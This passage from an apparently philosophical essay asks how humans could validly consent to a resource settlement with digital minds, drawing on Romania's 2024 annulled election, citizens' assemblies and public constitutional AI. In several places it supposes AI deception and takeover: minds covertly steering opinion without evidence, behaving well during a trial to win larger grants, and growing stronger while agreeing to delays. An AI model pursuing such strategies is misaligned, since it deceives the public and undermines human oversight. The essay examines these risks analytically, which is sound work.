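Voters can also spoil a result by copying a good source. Suppose 20% of a large electorate copy a source that is right 90% of the time, while the other 80% are each independently right 55% of the time. When the source is right, 64% of voters are right, and when it is wrong, only 44% are. The majority therefore always agrees with the source and is right 90% of the time, whereas without any copying it would almost always be right.

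Real voters are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to one another. Several rival sources that make different mistakes would do less damage than a single source, because some of their errors would cancel out.

The points so far concern whether a vote reaches the right answer, which is a separate question from whether the voters consent to the result. If a source were never wrong, voters who wanted the right answer would do best to copy it, but even a surgeon who is never wrong may not operate on a patient who refuses. People can also consent to a mistake, as when a man reads a boat's inspection report and then agrees to pay too much for the boat.

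Copying someone else's choice does not always invalidate consent. A patient who tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best has consented if she understood that she was leaving the decision to him and could have said no. Copying is more troubling if the digital mind that everyone copies is also the one asking for the planets.

### Romania cancels an election

Courts have seldom had to decide whether online persuasion spoiled a vote, but Romania's Constitutional Court did in December 2024. Călin Georgescu, an independent whom pollsters had given almost no chance, had won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. He had not taken part in any televised debates, but his campaign had received millions of views on TikTok, and he declared that he had spent nothing on the campaign.

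On 2 December, after a recount, the court confirmed the result. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) explains that the court applied a law allowing annulment if fraud had affected which candidates reached the runoff, and found no fraud. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence agencies. On 6 December, after voting in the runoff had begun abroad, the judges unanimously annulled the whole election. They acted on their own initiative, citing their general duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure.

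The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) reports the Romanian judges' reasons. The judges held that platform algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate and that his material lacked the labels required on election advertising. They also thought a campaign on that scale must have cost money. They said his non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI had put the other candidates at a disadvantage. These findings mostly concern hidden sponsorship and unequal exposure, which correspond to deception and dominance among the five faults.

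Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the declassified documents contained no concrete proof of Russian interference. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, Iohannis's former party, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. President Nicușor Dan has since said that Russian influence was not the legal ground for the annulment, as Nitu (2026) reports in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*.

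In November 2026 the presidency defended the ruling against a critical report by AUR, a nationalist party. According to *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (Rachieru, 2026), the presidency admitted that the evidence was incomplete when the court ruled, but said that later checks had confirmed it. It also argued that the distortion had clearly affected the outcome, because Georgescu had been polling at 3% two weeks before he won 23%.

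That striking rise doesn't show how much of his support came from breaking the rules, because lawful videos could have won votes too. Even exit polls placed other candidates ahead of him, so pollsters may have been underestimating him all along.

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. If the people won over by the unlawful part of his campaign would otherwise not have voted, that part must have won him at least about one in six of his votes to have put him in the runoff. Elena Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so the unlawful part could have changed who faced Georgescu by taking 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from her. Lasconi nevertheless called the annulment illegal.

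Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case because the right to free elections in the European Convention normally covers only legislative elections. The court did not decide whether the annulment was justified. Romanian authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Dan won. The rerun couldn't show whom voters would have chosen in 2024 without the unlawful campaign, because the candidates and circumstances had changed.

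The ruling is still disputed. The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, says it alerted the world to the risks of digital technologies and AI (Ilie, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*, 2026). Augustin Zegrean, a former president, called it a black stain on the court's history in an interview (Novacovici and Hera, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*, 2026).

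### Must anyone prove that the result changed?

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out standards for annulling elections without judging the Romanian ruling. A court should annul a vote only as a last resort, and only if irregularities may have affected the outcome. Its reasons should identify the violations and the evidence, and should not rest solely on classified intelligence. The commission thinks that genuine and objective doubts about the result are enough, and that requiring proof of a changed result would be too strict.

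National tests differ, as the commission's comparison shows:

| Country | What a court must find |
|---|---|
| Norway and Romania | The irregularities probably affected the result |
| Estonia, Mexico, Serbia and South Korea | They possibly affected it |
| Germany | There is a concrete and not entirely remote possibility that they affected who won seats |
| Austria | Someone broke a rule meant to prevent manipulation |

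Romania's law is among the most demanding. In its ruling of 6 December, the court did not mention the statute on annulling presidential elections, though it had applied that statute four days earlier.

Austria's test is almost entirely about the process. In 2016 its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff because officials had given early results to the media and mishandled postal votes. The judges had no evidence of deliberate fraud, but the irregularities involved about 78,000 votes, more than the winning margin of about 31,000. Alexander Van der Bellen, the original winner, also won the rerun.

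A Swiss case is closer to a referendum on a settlement. In 2016 voters narrowly rejected an initiative to end a tax penalty on married couples. The government had told them that about 80,000 couples with two incomes were affected, but the true figure was about 454,000. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in 2019. It did not require proof that anyone had lied or that the correct figure would have changed the result.

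Requiring proof that influence changed the result would favour whoever hid it best. A digital mind could leave so little evidence that nobody could estimate how many votes it had won. Judging a vote only by its process avoids this problem but invites sabotage. Opponents of a settlement could secretly run thousands of fake accounts supporting it, then reveal them if they lost to void the result.

The rule for gifts suggests a compromise. If a digital mind had dominated voters' information and stood to gain from the result, a court could presume that the vote was tainted unless the digital mind showed otherwise. Fake accounts run by opponents would not trigger the presumption, because they wouldn't be evidence that the digital mind was dominant. The compromise would be unfair to a digital mind that had become dominant by being the most reliable source, but to rebut the presumption, that mind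 would only have to show that voters had also heard from capable, independent critics.

Existing election law might not apply if a digital mind dominated what voters heard before a vote. The Venice Commission finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, and says that success online doesn't by itself break any rule. If a digital mind labeled every advertisement, disclosed every payment and said nothing false, courts might have no violation to punish, even if voters had heard from no one else.

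### Can consent be partly valid?

Influence may spoil only part of an agreement. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has consented to that operation even if the surgeon also removes a kidney. The Vienna Convention lets a defrauded state cancel the whole treaty or, under certain conditions, only the affected clauses. One condition is that those clauses were not an essential basis of the other side's consent. If digital minds had lied about mining on Mars, people might cancel the mining clause and keep the rest of the settlement, unless the digital minds had accepted the rest mainly to get the mines. The convention does not allow this separation when one side obtained the treaty by coercion.

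Courts can also annul a vote in only some places. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ordered a rerun of the 2021 federal election in 455 of Berlin's 2,256 polling districts, because problems such as missing ballot papers had affected only some of them. Influence through a personal adviser would be present in every district. Even if it affected only some voters, officials couldn't remove their votes and count the rest, because the ballot is secret.

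Since larger commitments require stricter conditions for consent, a yes vote after a lopsided campaign could justify a five-year trial that people could easily end, even if it couldn't justify a permanent sale.

### Influence over decades

The Romanian judges could compare a sudden result with recent polls, but slow influence would leave no sudden jump to detect. If an adviser raised support for a settlement by half a percentage point a year, a poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would not reliably show the change from one year to the next. After forty years, everyone could see that support had risen by twenty points, but they might not know why.

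Large changes in opinion often have innocent causes. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. Campaigners, television and gay people coming out to their families may all have contributed, though it is hard to say how much each did. Few people would call the new majority invalid for that reason.

Researchers can sometimes measure how one influence affects a vote if it reaches different places at different times. Cable companies introduced Fox News town by town from 1996, and in a 2007 study Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that by 2000 the channel had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that received it. An AI adviser that became available everywhere in the same week would not allow such a comparison. A staggered launch would help only if someone had recorded opinions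 beforehand.

Internal documents can reveal an intent to mislead that polls cannot. American tobacco companies spent decades encouraging doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of pages of their internal records public. In 2006 a federal judge relied on such records in finding that the companies had deceived the public for about fifty years. Similar records might show that a digital mind had planned to change people's opinions. But if its makers' training had slanted its advice, and neither they nor the digital mind had noticed, there might be no plan to find.

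## What procedure would come closest to valid consent?

Slow influence may leave no evidence for a court to find, so voters would need protection before negotiations began. They would also need a way to decide together. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, Audrey Tang, call for a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

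Their aim is to slow AI development, not to make a settlement with digital minds. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a slower pace earlier that month, but no company or government wants to slow down alone. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, each hunter prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

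Staying in a stag hunt takes more trust as the party grows. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. A hunter with one companion should stay if the companion is more than 30% likely to stay. With five companions who decide independently, each would have to be about 79% likely to stay.

Landemore and Tang think rivals need a way to verify one another's conduct and a witness they all believe. Outside evaluators could work inside the AI companies, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom a company brought in to judge it by limits it set itself. Ordinary people from many countries would have less reason to lie for any one side. But they couldn't inspect an AI system themselves, so rivals would still have to trust the technical staff who did.

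If one government thought another was about to make a private deal with digital minds, it might rush to sign first on poor terms. A trusted assembly could reduce that risk by reporting that nobody had signed. But that trust alone wouldn't give it the authority to accept terms for everyone else.

### From chatbots to a global assembly

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, describes how to build up to a global assembly in three tiers. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, and produce a draft within months. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online, and AI systems would facilitate. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. In *Why picking citizens at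 random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for choosing members by lottery.

Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly, and governments to fund it and promise to act on the results. No court could enforce the document. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would gain influence as governments and campaigners cited it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or supplies of computer chips. This could put pressure on governments, but a non-binding declaration can't transfer control of the planet.

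Landemore accepts that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the constitutions. This is a good defence of a document people can amend, but it doesn't help if the document gives away something they can't recover.

### The assemblies of 2021 and 2026

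De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues (2025) date the theory of a global citizens' assembly to 2011 and the first real one to 2021. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers picked 100 points on the map through a lottery that used NASA's data on population density. Local groups then recruited people near each point. The 100 members discussed the climate online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and presented a declaration at the 2021 UN climate conference.

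*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that the assembly's members had diverse backgrounds but similar views. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth or the reality of climate change, possibly because experts had set the limits of the discussion. Many members treated facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. Experts pre-recorded their testimony, so members had little chance to challenge it. Poor internet connections, uneven translation and a lack of free time also made it harder for some members to take part. The assembly struggled to influence the climate negotiations. The evaluators were sympathetic critics, since their lead had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

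A permanent successor first met on 17 January 2026 (DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80*, 2026). Local groups each found five to ten candidates, and an algorithm picked one from each place so that the members together resembled the world's population (Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*). Members received pay, and a local host helped each of them with translation (Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*).

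The 105 members spent 42 hours on food and climate and agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points. Rich Wilson, an organiser, writes that nobody engineered this rise. The members may well have responded to good evidence, but one-sided evidence could have produced the same figure. The recommendations bind no government. DeSmog reported that discussions on AI would follow later in 2026.

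An assembly this small could misjudge what humanity would think. If 45% of people would support a settlement after studying it carefully, a random group of 105 would still have about a 15% chance of producing a majority in favour, compared with less than 0.1% for a group of 1,000. Even a perfect sample could show only what others would probably decide. Curato and colleagues say the members of the 2021 assembly represented only themselves, so their agreement could not count as anyone else's consent. An assembly is better suited to drafting terms that other people can refuse.

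The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly limits assemblies to setting values and acceptable risks in advance, and later reviewing whether institutions respected them. Experts would diagnose technical faults, and officials would handle emergencies within limits the assembly had set. An assembly could therefore decide how much risk from a treaty bot was acceptable, but not whether the bot's code was safe.

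### Measuring the will of humanity

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want to measure what everyone wants instead of asking a sample to decide. They define the will of humanity as the set of every person's final, considered preferences about all possible futures. In principle, a computer could store these in a table with a row for each person and a column for each future. Konya and colleagues want a "universally legitimate" signal of this will to be a public good that can guide governments and AI systems.

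Someone would still have to turn the table into a decision. Suppose three groups rate their options for the solar system out of 100:

| Share of humanity | Sale | Lease | No settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| 35% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 25% | 10 | 20 | 60 |

The sale has the highest average rating, at 46. The lease would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote. Refusing a settlement would leave the least satisfied group happier than the sale or the lease would, since no group rates it below 30. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they need a rule for combining preferences but don't say which one is right.

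Most of the table would also be empty, because hardly anyone has considered more than a few possible futures. A language model could predict the missing answers, but predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting their consent. The signal would be more useful as a yearly record of what people want, so that researchers would at least know how opinion had changed before a vote.

### Public constitutions for AI

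Anthropic's constitutional AI trains models to follow written principles. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a constitution written by a company can't give AI systems legitimate authority, because people often can't follow how a model reached a particular decision and because the principles don't come from a self-governing political community. Abiri proposes that citizens write the constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that every leading model in their jurisdiction be trained on it. The proposal also includes AI courts.

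The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes a small precedent, in which about a thousand Americans helped write principles that Anthropic used to train a model. Landemore reports that that model was less biased than Anthropic's standard model in some areas.

This approach suits a treaty bot because the people it protects could debate its principles before anyone built it. But making the principles public wouldn't reveal a hidden flaw, and Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that the training works as its developers intend. The approach also relies on an existing political community, and humanity as a whole isn't one.

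It would be a bad way to get consent from digital minds, since the training could simply make them agree.

### Protecting voters before negotiations

Researchers could record people's views and their reasons before digital minds have anything to gain by changing them. If support for a sale later rose from 30% to 65%, researchers could use the record to see which reasons had changed. The record would come too late to show what people would think without AI, since ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Early opinions may also be poorly informed, so a change could be an improvement.

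Bostrom and Shulman suggest a stronger check for digital minds, letting an earlier saved copy of a mind veto later changes to it. Humans have no saved copies, but 2,000 volunteers could avoid the campaign and then study the final terms with independent advisers. If only 45% of them supported the settlement, compared with 65% of the public, officials would have a reason to delay the vote. The volunteers might not be representative, though, and friends who had heard the campaign could still influence them.

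A second protection is to limit how the digital minds campaign. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping extremely persuasive AI out of use until better defences exist, or letting people talk to it only through a "guardian" AI that evaluates its arguments. They compare limits on these AIs' speech to campaign finance laws that restrict billionaires. A simpler rule might let digital minds publish one statement and answer written questions at human length, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human length and speed. But humans who expected to profit from the settlement could campaign on the digital minds' behalf, and banning digital minds from campaigning altogether would be unfair because their future is also at stake.

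Voters could get independent advice from experts, but someone has to choose the experts. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, found little guidance for organisers on how to select witnesses or present evidence. An assembly could first discuss the issue without witnesses, then call its own and question them live. This would avoid some of the problems of 2021, unless the witnesses had all learned about digital minds from the same AI.

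Rival AI advisers could expose one another's omissions. Landemore suggests having several models debate so that their disagreements are recorded, but notes that a few companies would still control the models. Suppose each of three advisers misses a dangerous clause 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But if a shared weakness makes them all miss the same tenth of dangerous clauses, adding a hundred more advisers with that weakness wouldn't catch those clauses. A digital mind drafting the terms could look for such weaknesses.

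### When the organisers use AI

The people running these safeguards would probably use AI themselves. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide, and explains that people are interested in using AI to run them because they are expensive and slow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools sorted submissions from over 100,000 people for a British consultation on AI safety in 2023. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes campaigners using AI to draft ballot proposals and gather signatures. Landemore used Claude to brainstorm how the parts of her plan would fit together, according to an editor's note.

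Help from AI models can bias a process without anyone intending it. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and less of the world's moral diversity. If such a model summarised everyone's views, it might leave out an unusual objection before any human had read it.

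Checking submissions by hand would catch some mistakes. If software misfiled 5% of 100,000 submissions, a random check of 500 would find about 25 errors. But if only 50 people had raised the most important objection, the check would have a 78% chance of missing all their submissions. Organisers could let anyone search the full archive and appeal to a human panel if their argument was missing. They could also write the ballot, choose the witnesses and count the votes without AI, which would be slower but would leave the most influential decisions to humans.

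### One procedure in six stages

Several of these ideas can work together:

1. Before negotiations, researchers record public opinion. Governments protect digital minds from abuse and ban permanent grants.
2. For five years, digital minds use a few asteroids and pay every human a share of the proceeds. Either side can end the trial.
3. An assembly of about 1,000 people, drawn by lottery, studies the trial and drafts terms.
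4. The human vote passes only with a majority in each of several large regions. Digital minds decide separately.
5. The terms last 30 years.
6. Renewal needs a majority of all adults and a separate majority of those who grew up under the settlement.

The trial comes before the drafting so that people can judge from experience. But digital minds could behave well for five years because they wanted a larger grant, and people could come to depend on the payments so much that they no longer felt able to refuse. Capping the payments and keeping human workers trained to replace any service the digital minds provided would leave refusal a realistic choice.

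At the first renewal, voters who grew up under the settlement would be aged 18 to 47, and would make up about three in five adults if the age structure stayed as it is now. Their separate vote would matter more if people stopped ageing, because without it the original signers could outvote newcomers for much longer. Some regions could keep schools and news services that digital minds did not run, so that younger voters' approval would not be a product of their schooling.

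Organised opponents would also have to survive for 30 years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on temporary assemblies instead of lasting democratic publics. An assembly disbands after drafting the terms, so unions, parties and newspapers would have to notice if the other side broke the terms.

### Applying it to the 99.99% bargain

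The drafting assembly could first question the bargain's numbers. Bostrom and Shulman describe several minimum shares that people might claim, and regard the case for each as weaker than the case for the one before. One of the smaller shares is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, and the 99.99% bargain would give each of today's eight billion people about twelve times that. But Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that existing humans might control a significant fraction, such as 10%, which is a thousand times what the bargain offers. Digital minds would still receive about nine-tenths of what the bargain would give them, so voters should be offered a 10% human share as an option.

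The first term could apply the bargain's ratio to sunlight instead of galaxies. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a 0.01% share would give humans more than 200,000 times what reaches the planet. Humans could live very comfortably on that, but digital minds holding the rest might be impossible to remove after 30 years. Even a grant of 1% of the Sun's output would give them over 20 million times the light that reaches Earth. The term could be enforced only if the grant was small enough for humans, or digital minds allied with them, to take back.

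The procedure would also have to forbid ships to other stars at first, since nobody could force a distant ship to return. Humanity would lose little of the cosmos by waiting. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of it beyond reach each year, so a century's delay would lose about one fifty-millionth, far less than even humanity's 0.01%.

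With these limits, a temporary grant would meet more of the conditions for consent than a permanent one:

| Condition | Small 30-year grant | Permanent 99.99% grant |
|---|---|---|
| An act of agreement | Met by people who vote yes | Met by people who vote yes |
| Competence | Met by most adults if the terms are clear | Doubtful if only digital minds can foresee the effects |
| Information | Partly met, because people have seen a trial | Missed, because nobody knows what they are giving up |
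| Freedom | Met only if people can safely refuse | Met only if people can safely refuse |
| Giving up only one's own share | Missed for children and the outvoted, for 30 years | Missed for them and everyone born later, for ever |

The last condition isn't met in either column. Regional majorities and a trustee for people not yet born would reduce the harm but wouldn't supply the missing consent. The biggest improvement from a short term is that the people who never agreed could still get their share back.

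### Who authorises the procedure?

Someone would have to choose the regions, the length of the trial and the size of the assembly before anyone had voted, and a vote on these rules would need its own rules. Landemore asks company heads to fund the start of her process and the UN to make sure the company heads don't own it, but nobody elected them, and the UN answers to governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, also needs official bodies to agree to include it.

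A short trial needs less authority than a permanent settlement, just as a neighbour may fix a burst pipe in an absent owner's house but may not sell the house. Governments could probably authorise the use of a few asteroids under treaties they already have the power to make. The assembly could then revise the rules for later stages so that the first organisers' choices weren't permanent, though those choices would still have influenced the result. If people rejected the whole procedure, that should count as refusing the settlement too.

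### Who pays for the delay?

Delay would favour whoever already had power. While an assembly met, AI companies would still own their systems and governments would still control most weapons. A company that expected to lose its digital minds as property might even fund endless consultations. But delay could also favour digital minds if they were quietly growing stronger, since they could agree to every delay and negotiate once humans had become weak.

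People would also miss out on what a settlement offered. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly half a billion would die during an eight-year trial and vote. If medicine from digital minds could have saved a tenth of them, the delay would lead to about 50 million avoidable deaths. Humans could prevent most of this loss by buying the medicine under an ordinary contract while they wait to decide whether to give away galaxies.

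The objection is stronger for digital minds, which might spend those eight years as property. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They also suggest that society may owe compensation to AIs it has restricted for safety, and could keep copies of early systems to benefit them later. A stored mind might lose little by waiting, but compensating a copy in 2060 might not make up for what a different copy suffered in 2030. Interim protections would therefore need to cover work, deletion and abuse from the first day. Creating fewer digital minds before the vote would also leave fewer waiting for its result.

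### Does waiting need consent too?

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, which supports a long wait. They would rather give people enough opportunity for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on its outcome. But without regulation, they expect the values of today's governments and voters to lose out to whatever reproduces fastest. A society that reached the resources of space first could also outgrow the others and leave them powerless.

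A useful delay would therefore need rules against mass copying and unauthorised launches, and someone to enforce them. Humans don't need digital minds' consent merely to postpone giving them Mars, just as an owner needs nobody's permission to keep a house off the market. But restricting digital minds, or humans who wanted to leave Earth with them, goes further than withholding Mars. Such restrictions would need a justification, such as preventing a takeover, and would need to end when the danger did.

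Repeated extensions could also make the delay permanent. To prevent this, the procedure could limit each extension to ten years and require the same regional majorities as for a settlement. If neither an extension nor a settlement passed, the ban on permanent grants could continue while restrictions on digital minds lapsed unless an independent court found a specific danger. People who wanted a settlement might still spend their whole lives outvoted by people who wanted to wait.
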